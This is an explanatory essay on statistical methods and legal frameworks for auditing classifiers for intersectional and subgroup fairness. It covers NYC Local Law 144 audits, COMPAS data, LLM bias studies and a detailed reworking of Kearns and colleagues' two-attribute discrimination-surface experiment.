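Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points. They used two standard datasets, one of US census records (Adult Income) and one of defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts re-offending. They randomly divided each dataset into training and test cases 20 times. For one small group of defendants, the 10-point rule found a violation in about half of the divisions, so the result depended on which people were in the test set. The new test never established a violation for that group. For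 a large census group, the new test found a violation that the 10-point rule missed, because the gap was under 10 points but there was enough data to rule out chance.

The second result also points to a weakness in the test, which checks whether the gap is exactly zero. With enough data, it will record a violation even when the gap is too small to matter. An auditor has to decide how large a gap is acceptable and should test whether the true gap exceeds that amount.

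*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* applies the same idea to training. Several existing methods penalize every gap between groups, including gaps that are only noise. The paper's regularizer, a term added to the training objective, mainly penalizes the part of a gap that exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A small additional term applies to all gaps but has little effect when none is statistically significant.

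How much this matters depends on the data. In tests of true positive rates, ordinary models had statistically established violations in an average of 61 of 221 groups in the census data and 27 of 35 in the COMPAS data. In a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, the average was 0.3 of 31. When the researchers removed the noise threshold and applied a strong penalty to the German data, the model's prediction error (log loss) rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, the score of a model that gives everyone a 50% chance. The predictions got worse because the model was trained to remove gaps that were mostly noise. In the COMPAS data, where most of the gaps were well established, removing the threshold made no difference.

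In the same paper, the researchers also measured how often a test detects a gap known to be real. They simulated groups with a true positive rate of 70%, against 85% for a large reference group. The test detected the 15-point gap in 9% of groups designed to have 5 truly positive cases, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. In the smallest groups, a finding of no violation is almost no evidence of whether the classifier is fair.

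### Bounds that hold for all groups together

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when groups overlap. Every black woman in the data is also counted among black people and among women, so the errors in the three estimates tend to be correlated. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) use the bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, to take advantage of this correlation.

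The auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data, with replacement, and recomputes the gap for every group. The auditor then scales each group's change from its original estimate to allow for group size, and records the largest. After several hundred repetitions, the 95th percentile of these largest changes sets the margin for all groups. The resulting bounds hold for every group at once with about 95% probability, so the auditor can pick out any group afterwards, including the worst one, without further correction. The method also works for infinite classes, such as linear threshold subgroups, if their VC dimension is finite.

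The method can't make up for missing data. The margins for small groups are wide, and the guarantee is approximate, becoming more accurate as the sample grows. In simulations where all the bounds were meant to hold at once in 90% of trials, they did so in 81% to 84% of trials with 100 cases and in 88% to 91% with 1,600.

When the aim is to flag groups for further investigation, Cherian and Candès limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. This is a looser standard than limiting the chance of even one false alarm. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the groups from smallest to largest p-value, which measures how surprising a group's result would be if it had no excessive gap. To keep the rate at 10%, the auditor finds the last group in the ranking whose p-value is at most 10% × its rank / the number of groups,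 then flags that group and every group ranked above it. If 1,000 of 10,000 groups have p-values of 0.01 or less, the auditor can flag all 1,000, whereas a Bonferroni correction would require p-values below 0.000005.

They applied this to the records of 6,781 defendants scored by COMPAS. They grouped the defendants by race, sex and age and looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above the average. Earlier work had found a high rate for black defendants, and they traced it to the younger ones. They also flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, which an audit by race alone could not have done.

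Cherian and Candès argue that the looser standard is acceptable because wrongly flagging a group does less harm than wrongly declaring a system fair. That is reasonable if the flag leads to further investigation. An auditor who cites one flagged group in court as proof of discrimination should use the stricter standard, because a 10% false discovery rate applies to the whole list and does not guarantee the result for any particular group on it.

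### Borrowing strength from other groups

Auditors can also handle small groups with partial pooling, which combines a group's data with data from other groups. Suppose the overall false positive rate is 25%, and a tool wrongly flagged 5 of the 8 truly negative defendants in one group, a rate of 62.5%. A simple version of pooling adds 20 imaginary defendants with the overall rate, 5 of them flagged, which gives 10 of 28, or 36%. If the group had 200 truly negative defendants and the same 62.5% rate, the estimate would be 59%. The less data a group has, the more pooling moves its estimate toward the overall rate. In full statistical models, the number of imaginary cases depends on how much the groups really differ, which is estimated from the data.

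Pooled estimates are usually more accurate on average, but they can hide the differences that a subgroup audit is meant to find. A more refined model moves each group's estimate towards the rate predicted from its race, sex and age separately. For the rule that accepts only black men and white women, that prediction is 50% for every combination, so in small samples pooling would make the rule look fairer than it is. Himmelreich and colleagues accept that Bayesian models of this kind may give better estimates than raw rates, but prefer confidence intervals, which they consider better suited to statistical and ethical evaluation. Pooling is useful for deciding which small groups to investigate first, but a pooled estimate close to the average is weak evidence that a small group is treated fairly.

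Auditors can also use cases whose outcome they don't know. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) describes a method by Gao and Gronsbell that predicts the missing outcomes and combines these cases with those whose outcomes are known. This can help auditors estimate error rates when true outcomes are expensive to obtain, but it doesn't help if the group hardly appears in the records.

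### Groups that are too small to test

One objection to a minimum group size is that it leaves out the people most at risk. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups are often underrepresented in data, so a group that is tiny in an audit may have many members in the population. An auditor who drops such groups leaves people unprotected because the data underrepresents them.

Keeping every group in the audit does not solve this, because the classifier passes by default when the test cannot detect a gap. Himmelreich and colleagues show that the result can depend heavily on the starting assumption. An "optimist" presumes that the model performs well enough for every group until the data prove otherwise, while a "pessimist" presumes the opposite. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time for a group of 25 people, which gives a 90% confidence interval of about 44% to 76%.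 If the required accuracy is 70%, the optimist passes the model and the pessimist fails it. A developer can therefore benefit from not collecting more data under the optimist's rule, but needs more data to pass under the pessimist's.

Correcting gaps in tiny groups during training may not help them much either. In the simulation from *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, groups with about six truly positive cases had an average gap of 20 points on new data. A penalty on all gaps reduced the gap in these groups by 9 points in the training data but by only 4 points on new data. The regularizer that discounts noise reduced it by 10 points in the training data and 7 on new data, with a similar loss of accuracy. This is one simulation with ten runs, but it suggests that discounting noisy gaps need not leave small groups worse off.

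The paper recommends treating a group as unresolved if no gap has been established, and reporting its size, its confidence interval and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If the group matters, the auditor can collect more data on it. When a group makes up 1% of the population, finding 125 members by random sampling means drawing about 12,500 people, so sampling the group directly takes far less work. The auditor can also test the larger groups that contain it, but this will reveal a problem only if it affects enough of their members.

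Some groups will remain too small whatever the auditor does, because few such people exist or few ever apply. For these groups, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends relying instead on evidence about how the decision procedure works, which facts it uses, how a protected attribute could influence the result, and what the organization has done in the past. In *DeGraffenreid*, for example, the company's hiring history and seniority rule together explain why the black women lost their jobs, however few of them there were.

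## Choosing which attributes to audit

An auditor who limits how many attributes define each group can keep a long list of them, but someone still has to draw up the list. Most lists are short. Němeček and colleagues observe that recent bias audits mostly ignore intersections. New York City requires audits of hiring software to check intersections, but only those of sex with race or ethnicity. An auditor can defend a short list on the basis of the law, the available records, the sample size, computing limits, the history of discrimination or the wishes of the people affected, but these grounds often favor different attributes.

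### What the law names

Local Law 144 bars employers in New York City from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculations. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor computes the selection rate of each sex, each of seven racial or ethnic categories, and each combination of the two. These 2 + 7 + 14 = 23 groups are all the groups that can be defined by one or both attributes. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead computes the share of each group that scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest rate in the same set (sexes, racial or ethnic categories, or combinations) to get its impact ratio. US agencies generally regard a ratio below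 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact (the "four-fifths rule"), but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

A fixed list stops a company from leaving out the attribute on which its tool does badly. In one of the rule's worked examples, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but it is 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An auditor free to publish only the comparison by sex could have presented this tool as passing.

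The drawback of a required list is that auditors rarely go beyond it. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected the 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months, and nearly all covered only the required categories. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8, but none of those low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone. If the city had required only that comparison, the published audits would have shown no violation of the four-fifths rule. Nobody can tell from these audits what a comparison by age or disability would have shown. Gerchick and colleagues want future laws to cover age, disability and pregnancy, and they cite earlier research that partly attributes the omission to industry lobbying.

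Whether even the short list gets audited depends on enforcement. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Anti-discrimination laws name many more grounds. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers employment, lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin, and separate statutes add age and disability. New York City's human rights law also covers sexual orientation, immigration status and, since 2023, height and weight. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has nine protected characteristics, including religion or belief, gender reassignment, and pregnancy and maternity. Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights adds language, property, birth and genetic features, and its list is open-ended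 because it is introduced with "such as".

Treating each of the nine characteristics protected by Britain's Equality Act as a yes-or-no attribute gives 19,683 conjunctions, which a computer can score in a moment. Finding out each applicant's religion or history of gender reassignment is harder. A list of protected characteristics also does not specify which combinations count. Section 14 of the Act would allow claims based on two characteristics together, but not three, and successive governments left it out of force for more than a decade.

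### The fear of too many protected classes

In *DeGraffenreid*, the case of the five black women laid off by General Motors, the federal district court in St. Louis refused in 1976 to consider race and sex together because it had found no earlier decision that treated black women as a special class. It also thought that combining the two statutory remedies would create a "super-remedy" that Congress had not intended, and warned that letting protected classes multiply would open "Pandora's box".

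Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, use the case to introduce the computational problem of auditing exponentially many groups. The court was right that combinations multiply quickly, but this is much less of a problem for a court than for an auditor. A plaintiff brings evidence about one group, so the court has one comparison to make, whereas an auditor has no plaintiff and has to search for the group.

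Crenshaw replied that considering one attribute at a time is not neutral. Courts modeled sex discrimination on the experience of white women and race discrimination on that of black men, so black women had protection only where their experience matched one of the two. She compared discrimination to traffic at a crossroads, where cars from one or several directions can injure someone in the middle. Requiring that person to prove a claim on race alone or sex alone is, in her analogy, like refusing to call an ambulance until someone has identified the driver responsible. An auditor who checks only single attributes makes the same choice as the court, even if the reason is convenience.

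Some later courts accepted claims that combined attributes. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court recognized discrimination against black women as a distinct form of discrimination. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a district court limited such claims to one attribute plus one more, to keep discrimination law from becoming a "many-headed Hydra". Capping groups at two attributes in an audit is the same kind of limit. But a cap of three is usually feasible for an auditor, so the court's concern about manageability gives little reason to stop at two.

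### What the records contain

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists the protected attributes that researchers use in 15 common datasets. Sex or gender appears in 12 of them, race in seven and age in five. Disability, religion and sexual orientation appear in none, and no dataset has more than three protected attributes.

The attributes available in a dataset often don't fully explain which ones auditors choose. For the Communities and Crime data, the survey names one protected attribute, the presence of black residents. Kim and colleagues used 18 attributes from the same 1,994 communities, and Kearns and colleagues used two in their best-known experiment. For a dataset of hospital patients with diabetes, the survey names only gender, but Serban's (2024) master's thesis, *Intersectional Bias in Public Datasets*, also analyzes race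 and age.

When an attribute is missing, auditors can sometimes add it. In *Gender Shades* (2018), a study of commercial software that guesses gender from photographs, Buolamwini and Gebru labeled the faces by skin type themselves. They found much higher error rates for darker-skinned women than for any other group. Němeček and colleagues note that this gap was larger than the sum of the separate gaps for skin type and gender.

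Records can also name an attribute but lack its value for many people. In the New York audits, 83% reported missing race or sex data for some applicants, and several had more applicants with missing data than without. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and *x* further applicants have unknown demographics, then the group's true selection rate is somewhere between:

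s / (a + x) and (s + x) / (a + x)

In the rule's example of a résumé-screening tool, the tool selected seven of 17 Native American women, and another 250 people were of unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Native American women, the group's selection rate could be anywhere from 3% (7/267) to 96% (257/267). Across the published audits, 70% of impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that the people with missing data had the same demographic mix as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

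In the European Union, data protection law restricts the collection of many of these attributes. The AI Act originally let only providers (developers) of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect bias. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) extended this permission to deployers (the organizations that use the systems) and to providers of other AI systems and models. Its recitals give the example of tools that score applications for public permits, where bias can keep some groups from public services. The change took effect on 27 July 2026 (Fazlioglu, 2026, *Rewriting the rules of AI*).

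The permission is now in Article 4a of the Act and has strict conditions, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives in full. An organization may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and no other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be adequate. It must pseudonymize the data, control who sees it, record why it needed it, and delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. No other party may have access, so an outside auditor may have to have the organization's own staff run the calculations.

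Article 4a does not require deployers, or providers of systems that are not high-risk, to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems have that duty, but the same reform postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In late 2026, EU law therefore permits auditing of sensitive attributes more widely than before, but the main duty to look for bias has not yet taken effect.

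These conditions also affect which attributes auditors are likely to choose. Racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are in the sensitive categories, but sex and age are not, so a company can audit by sex and age with much less legal work. Having to justify each sensitive attribute in writing is a useful discipline, but it is hard to show that an attribute is strictly necessary before checking whether the system treats people differently because of it.

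### Using an area's racial composition

When people's race isn't recorded, auditors often know where those people live and what share of the area's residents are black or white. Auditors can use this information to check whether a system treats mostly black areas differently from mostly white ones, but it may not show how the system treats black and white individuals.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from area A, where 80% of applicants are black, and 1,000 from area B, where 20% are black. The other applicants are white. The lender approves 40% of applicants in A and 60% in B. Each row of the table is consistent with those figures.

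| Treatment within each area | Area A: black / white | Area B: black / white | All black applicants | All white applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 40% / 40% | 60% / 60% | 44% | 56% |
| Lower rates for black applicants | 33% / 67% | 33% / 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Higher rates for black applicants | 45% / 20% | 100% / 50% | 56% | 44% |

In the last row, black applicants are approved more often than white applicants in both areas and overall, although the area with more black applicants has the lower approval rate. Inferring how individuals are treated from area averages is the ecological fallacy.

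The auditor can still calculate limits on each group's approval rate. In area A the lender approved 400 people, and at most 200 of them were white, so between 200 and 400 were black. In area B, between 0 and 200 of the people approved were black. The approval rate for all 1,000 black applicants is therefore between 20% and 60%. More segregated areas give tighter limits. If black applicants made up 95% of applicants in area A and 5% in area B, and each area's approval rate stayed the same, the range would be 35% to 45% for black applicants and 55% to 65% for white applicants. The auditor could then conclude that black applicants had the lower rate overall, but not that the lender treated them differently within each area.

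A common refinement adds each person's surname. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which has used the method to check lenders, described its version in 2014. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are black and 60% are white. Suppose also that an area is home to three of every 10,000 black people in the country and one of every 10,000 white people. The probability that a resident with that surname is black is then:

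(0.4 × 3) / (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1) = 67%

This assumes that among people of the same race, surname and place of residence are unrelated.

The auditor can use such probabilities as weights, counting this person as two-thirds black and one-third white. But the weighted rates may be wrong even if every probability is correct. In the lending example, weighting by area composition gives a 44% approval rate for black applicants in all three rows, because the calculation uses only the area totals. The true rates are 44%, 33% and 56%. Surnames help by separating people within an area, but errors remain if the lender's decisions depend on race in ways that surname and area don't capture.

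These difficulties don't arise when the classifier makes predictions about areas themselves. In the Communities and Crime experiment, each prediction is about a community, so the percentages of white and black residents directly describe what is being classified. A gap found there is a finding about communities, and extending it to their residents requires the same caution.

### What the sample and the computer can handle

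A small sample is a good reason to leave a group out of the tests, but a weaker reason to drop an attribute. A dataset with too few disabled Asian women to test may still have enough disabled people overall, and an auditor who drops disability can't test that larger group either.

New York's rule rightly lets auditors exclude groups rather than attributes, but it uses the wrong measure of size, a group's share of the data. An auditor may omit the impact ratio of any category with less than 2% of the data, provided the summary gives a reason and still reports the category's size and rate. In the résumé example, the lowest impact ratio, 0.79, belongs to the 17 Native American women, who are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor may omit it. Omitting it is defensible because one more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

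But precision depends on the number of people in a group, not on their share of applicants. In the "culture fit" example, the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women are 2.4% of applicants, so the auditor must publish a ratio for them. With a million applicants, the auditor could omit a group of 15,000, because it would be only 1.5% of the total. Gerchick and colleagues found that auditors often left out ratios for Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants. A minimum number of cases would be a better rule.

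Computing time is a good reason to drop attributes only for linear threshold subgroups, since a cap keeps an audit of conjunctions manageable. Keeping just two attributes also lets an auditor plot the result, with one attribute's weight on each horizontal axis and the unfairness as height, so a reader can see the whole group class at once. This is useful for demonstrating a method, but ease of plotting has no bearing on which people a system harms.

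### Documented harm and public demand

History is a more principled basis for choosing attributes. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* recommends defining unfairness narrowly for each problem and giving a historical justification for any adjustment to the algorithm. For example, a Southern college that discriminated against black applicants until the 1970s should use a different model from a historically black college. The paper warns that broad definitions allow "mission creep", in which developers justify arbitrary changes by appealing to some notion of fairness.

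This approach gives the auditor a reason for choosing each attribute, and outsiders can examine that reason. It also shortens the list considerably. According to the paper, a typical survey has 6 options for religion, 7 for race, 20 for country of origin and 3 for sexual orientation. Those options combine into 2,520 fully specified groups, and few organizations have a documented history with more than a handful of them.

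However, harm to a group is documented only if someone has looked for it. The *DeGraffenreid* court found no precedent for treating black women as a class, and its refusal to consider the claim helped keep harm to them undocumented. Auditors who test only groups with a documented history of harm will rarely document harm to other groups. A new system can also harm people whom older institutions did not single out. For example, speech software that screens interviews may fail for people with a particular accent, whatever the employer's past record.

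Asking affected people can fill some of these gaps, since applicants may know of problems that no dataset records. New York's rule went through two rounds of public comment, and the responses influenced which groups it covers. The second draft clarified that auditors must calculate impact ratios separately for combinations of sex and race. The final version added the 2% exclusion and a count of people with unknown demographics. The city's notice lists employers, employment agencies, law firms, developers and advocacy organizations among the commenters but does not mention job applicants, though some may have commented as members of the public. Consultation tends to favor groups that have organizations to represent them, which small intersectional groups often lack. Some people may also want protection but not want an employer to record their sexual orientation or health.

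### Which intersections deserve attention

Philosophers disagree about whether an audit should start from combinations of attributes. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Youjin Kong (2022) argues that most technical work misunderstands intersectionality by focusing on how attributes such as race and gender intersect, when the original idea concerned how forms of oppression such as racism and sexism intersect. Kong also argues that auditors face a dilemma. They can either keep dividing groups with no natural end or stop somewhere and so select protected groups arbitrarily, which is the problem subgroup fairness was supposed to solve.

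Gamma-unfairness illustrates Kong's first point, because it doesn't account for whether a gap favors or disadvantages a group, or for the group's place in society. In New York's résumé example, white applicants have the highest score, about 0.013, because the tool selects them more often than average and there are many of them. An auditor concerned with oppression would report the same data as a shortfall for black and other applicants and look into why the tool produces it.

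Kong's dilemma is less persuasive. A stopping point is arbitrary only if the auditor has no reason for it, and sample size, history and a cap on the number of attributes are all possible reasons. But these are different kinds of reason, and a group too small to measure may still have the strongest moral claim to attention. Himmelreich and colleagues' principle of minimal justice (no lower standard for disadvantaged groups) implies that auditors should spend more on data about such groups instead of leaving them untested.

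An account of oppression is therefore most useful for deciding where to collect extra data and which groups to test first. It is less suitable for limiting the search, because checking every combination of two or three recorded attributes takes little computation and can find a disadvantaged group that no theory predicted.

### When the auditor can create the cases

Audits of language models face different limits, because the auditor can write as many cases as needed and change only the demographic details. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned identities. They crossed gender with race, which suit résumés because a name can signal both. The models scored women higher and black men lower than otherwise similar candidates. Comparing candidates by gender alone or race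 alone would have obscured this pattern.

Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, covered more characteristics. They presented each of 1,000 emergency department cases in 32 versions, one with no demographic label and 31 with different labels, including race, housing status, income and sexual orientation. Testing nine models produced more than 1.7 million responses. Choosing a set of labels kept the number of versions manageable, since fully crossing even 18 yes-or-no attributes would require 262,144 versions of every case.

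An auditor can give each prompt a random value for each of the 18 attributes instead of testing every version. Any group defined by two attributes then appears in about a quarter of the prompts, and any group defined by three in about an eighth. With 10,000 different cases, that is about 1,250 prompts per three-attribute group, well above the 460 or so needed to detect a 10-point gap. The same 10,000 prompts can be used to test every group, so the number of queries is a weaker reason for keeping to two attributes than it first seems.

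The results apply only to the cases the auditor wrote. A model may respond differently to a stated disability than to the employment gaps that a real disabled applicant's résumé might contain. Combining characteristics at random can also produce implausible people, and a model may recognize a prompt that lists 18 characteristics as a test.

### Letting the data choose

Auditors can also use the data to pick the attributes. Serban used an algorithm to rank the attributes most at risk of discrimination in four public datasets, then combined the highest-ranked ones in pairs. The models were less fair to the resulting groups than to groups defined by one attribute. Ranking is useful when there are many candidate attributes, and it can pick out ones that no law protects.

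Ranking attributes one at a time can miss the worst cases. If a rule accepts only black men and white women, ranking attributes by differences in acceptance rates would put race and sex last, so the auditor would never examine the two together. Ranking pairs of attributes avoids this particular failure, and 18 attributes form only 153 pairs.

Choosing attributes after seeing the results can also produce false findings. The 153 pairs define 612 groups, and about 31 of them would fail a test at the 5% level by chance alone. An auditor who reports only the most striking pair, as if they had planned to test it, will almost certainly report noise. Auditors can also hide real bias by leaving out an inconvenient attribute. Gerchick and colleagues mention a similar risk, "discrimination-hacking", in which auditors select the data or models that give the most favorable figures.

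Auditors can guard against false findings by splitting the data. The auditor randomly assigns people to two halves, keeping each person's records together. The auditor can search the first half freely, using any method to rank groups, then writes down a few groups and the expected direction of each gap, and tests only those groups in the second half. Because the second half played no part in the choice, its estimates are not exaggerated by the selection of the groups that looked worst.

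Splitting does not necessarily save data. As in the earlier calculations, suppose the auditor wants to detect a 10-point gap from a rate of 20%. Testing all 612 groups with a Bonferroni correction takes about 366 cases per group. Testing five screened groups takes about 187 cases per group in the test half, or 374 per group in the whole dataset. If screening leaves only one group, it takes 125 cases in the test half, or 250 in all, but the screening half has to be large enough to pick out the right group. Splitting is therefore most useful when the search is too flexible for the auditor to count the groups considered.

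Splitting the data does not stop an auditor from quietly dropping an attribute. To prevent this, the auditor should fix a core list of attributes on legal and historical grounds before seeing any decisions, and publish the results for all of them, including those that show no gap. The auditor should report groups found by screening in a separate table, with the number of candidates considered. The auditor should also split the data only once and record the random seed, because repeating the split until a welcome result appears brings back the problem that splitting was meant to solve.

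## A complete audit on two attributes: the racial composition of communities

Kearns and colleagues ran their brute-force audit on two attributes, the percentages of white and of black residents, to check whether the faster auditor they used in the rest of their experiments was missing any unfairness. They audited a classifier they had trained for the study, which predicts which US communities have a high rate of violent crime.

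### The data

The Communities and Crime dataset covers 1,994 communities. It combines social and economic data from the 1990 census with a 1990 survey of police departments and FBI crime figures for 1995, according to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009). It includes 122 attributes for making predictions, each with a plausible connection to crime.

In their first paper on subgroup fairness, Kearns and colleagues counted a community as high-crime if its violent crime rate was in the top 30%. A rule that calls every community low-crime is therefore wrong 30% of the time. About 1,396 communities are truly low-crime, and the classifier makes a false positive when it labels one of them high-crime.

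Nearly all of the 18 protected attributes describe race. They include the percentages of white, black, Hispanic and Asian residents, the average income of each racial group and the racial makeup of the police force. A few are only related to race, such as the percentage of residents who do not speak English well. The researchers acknowledged that other attributes in the data, such as those on gender, arguably need protection too. The dataset had an unusually high number of protected attributes, all numeric, although larger and newer datasets existed.

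The attributes on police forces are less complete than the rest. The survey covered only departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so many communities have no police data, according to OpenML's description of a related version of the dataset. The percentages of white and black residents come from the census and don't have this problem.

### Why the researchers kept two attributes

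The faster auditor is a heuristic that uses linear regression to look for a group with an unusual false positive rate. The true worst score is at least as high as that of any group it finds, but if it finds none, either the classifier is fair or the search missed an unfair group.

A failed search does more damage during training than in a single audit. In each round of Kearns and colleagues' training method, the auditor looks for the worst group, and the method adjusts the classifier to reduce the unfairness to the groups found so far. The method makes no correction for a group that the auditor never finds. Kearns and colleagues worried that their trained models might "look more fair than they really are".

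Ruling this out means scoring every group, which a grid of weights makes practical for two attributes but not for 18. Using two attributes also let the researchers plot every group's unfairness in a single picture. These reasons explain why they used two attributes, but the paper gives no reason for choosing this pair over, say, the percentages of Hispanic and Asian residents.

### From weights to a surface

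Each of the 400 groups is defined by a pair of weights on the grid, one for the white percentage and one for the black percentage. A community belongs to the group if the weighted sum of its two percentages is zero or more. The 20 values for each weight probably run from −1.0 to 0.9.

These rules make sense only if the auditor first centers the data by subtracting each attribute's average from its values. Percentages are never negative, so without centering, any two positive weights would put every community in the group, and any two negative weights would exclude nearly all of them. About half of the 400 groups would be of these two kinds, and they would score zero.

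The paper does not mention centering, but its results imply that the researchers centered the percentages or shifted them in a similar way. They report that 245 of the groups (61.25%) scored above 0.02, whereas only about 200 could have scored above zero on uncentered percentages. The instructions for their GerryFair program, *Rich Subgroup Fairness*, also suggest centering, because the example command for the communities data turns it on.

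Suppose the average community is 80% white and 10% black, and the weights are 0.5 for white and −0.5 for black. In a community that is 90% white and 4% black, the white share is 10 points above average and the black share is 6 points below. Its total is 0.5 × 10 + (−0.5) × (−6) = 8, so it is in the group. A community that is 50% white and 40% black has a total of −30, so it is outside the group.

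The auditor then computes the group's gamma-unfairness. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 140 of the 1,396 low-crime communities, a false positive rate of 10%. The group contains half of the low-crime communities, 698, and 126 of the 140 false positives. Its false positive rate is 18%, 8 points above the overall rate. Its low-crime members are 35% of all communities. Its gamma-unfairness is therefore 0.35 × 0.08 = 0.028.

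At the overall rate, the group would have 70 false positives. It has 56 more, which is 2.8% of the 1,994 communities, so multiplying a group's score by 1,994 gives its surplus or shortfall of false positives.

After scoring all 400 groups, the researchers plotted the scores against the two weights and called the result a discrimination surface. The surface is flat at zero if the classifier treats every group alike.

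### How the surface changed during training

In round 1, the researchers had trained the classifier only for accuracy. The worst group scored 0.028, as in the invented example, which is a surplus or shortfall of about 56 communities. That is a lot, since the 12% error rate they report for an unconstrained model on this data implies only about 240 errors in total. The paper gives no group sizes or rates, so the same score could come from a smaller group with a wider gap, such as a group with a fifth of the low-crime communities and a gap of 20 points.

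The false positives were concentrated in whiter communities. The researchers subtracted each group's false positive rate from the overall rate, so a negative number means the group's rate was higher than the overall rate. Groups with a positive weight on white residents and a negative weight on black residents averaged −0.0242, and groups with the opposite signs averaged 0.0247. These averages are almost the same finding, because reversing both weights swaps a group for the communities outside it.

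Many readers would expect a crime model to wrongly flag communities with more black residents instead. The paper does not explain why the errors run the other way, so anyone repeating the audit should first check how the data codes the crime label. If "positive" meant low crime, a false positive would be a high-crime community that the classifier labeled low-crime, and finding more of those among whiter communities would be much less surprising.

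The researchers set the allowed unfairness to zero and ran the training. By round 7 the pattern had reversed, with more false positives in mostly black communities, and by round 13 it had switched back. The swings then shrank, and by round 37 the surface was noticeably flatter. In round 1,301 the worst of the 400 groups scored below 0.0028, which corresponds to a surplus or shortfall of fewer than six communities.

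A classifier with a flat surface can still be useless. A rule that calls every community low-crime has no false positives, so its surface is perfectly flat, but it misses every high-crime community. The paper doesn't report the error rate in round 1,301 of this experiment. When the researchers trained on all 18 protected attributes, cutting the unfairness found by the heuristic auditor from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error from 12% to 16%. In Kearns and colleagues' first paper, removing the unfairness completely raised the error to about 21%.

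The method also produces a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, one of which is chosen at random for each decision. The mixture's false positive rates are averages over those choices, so its surface can be flat even if some classifiers make more mistakes on whiter communities and others on communities with more black residents. This may be acceptable if the user makes a new random choice for every community, but applying one classifier everywhere could bring back the gap.

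### The cost of auditing in every round

The researchers ran the brute-force audit in each round, alongside the heuristic auditor that guided the training. Checking 400 groups against 1,994 records takes 797,600 checks. Over 1,301 rounds that is about 1.04 billion checks, which would take about ten seconds on a computer that makes 100 million a second. A grid on four attributes has 400 times as many groups, so the same run would take about 415 billion checks, or a little over an hour.

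Some training runs are much longer. With all 18 protected attributes, most runs on the communities data took 6,000 to 8,000 rounds to settle. On a sample of US census records, training had not settled after about 180,000 rounds, according to Kearns and colleagues. With a run that long on a dataset the size of the communities data, the two-attribute audit would take 24 minutes instead of ten seconds, and the four-attribute audit would take nearly a week instead of an hour.

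Auditing less often is an easy way to reduce computation. When plotting is on, AIF360, an open-source toolkit that includes a later version of the method, computes the surface every ten rounds by default. It also uses the first two protected columns unless the user names others, so by default the order of the columns determines which attributes the audit covers.

With two attributes, the auditor can save far more by replacing the grid with an exact method that turns a line past the communities one at a time. The communities' racial composition doesn't change between rounds, so the auditor needs to sort them by angle only once. In each round, the auditor turns the line half a circle around the average community. Each time the line passes a community, the auditor updates the counts of low-crime communities and false positives on one side and recomputes the score.

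This takes 1,994 steps to count the first group and 1,994 more to turn the line. Over 1,301 rounds the total is about 5.2 million steps, compared with about a billion checks for the grid, and the method scores every group that a line through the average can define. Running it on all 153 pairs of the 18 attributes would take about 794 million steps, so the researchers could have checked every pair exactly in fewer steps than the number of checks the grid needed for one pair.

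### What the grid left out

Many of the 400 pairs of weights define the same group, and opposite directions have the same score. If the grid runs from −1.0 to 0.9, that leaves at most 128 different scores above zero, whereas the exact method would compute up to 1,994.

The repetition also affects the 61.25% figure, which is a share of weight pairs. Equal weights with opposite signs appear 18 times in the grid, while a pair such as 0.9 and −1.0 appears once. The figure therefore shows that much of the surface was high, but it does not measure the proportion of distinct groups, or of communities, that had a problem.

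The groups that the grid missed are similar to the ones it included. About 16 communities lie on average between adjacent grid lines, so a group halfway between two lines differs from the nearest listed group by about eight communities. If all eight were false positives, the score could differ by nearly 0.004. A difference that large is unlikely, because the classifier labels most low-crime communities correctly, and it would hardly change the finding in round 1. But it is more than the 0.0028 reported at the end, so that limit applies only to the groups on the grid.

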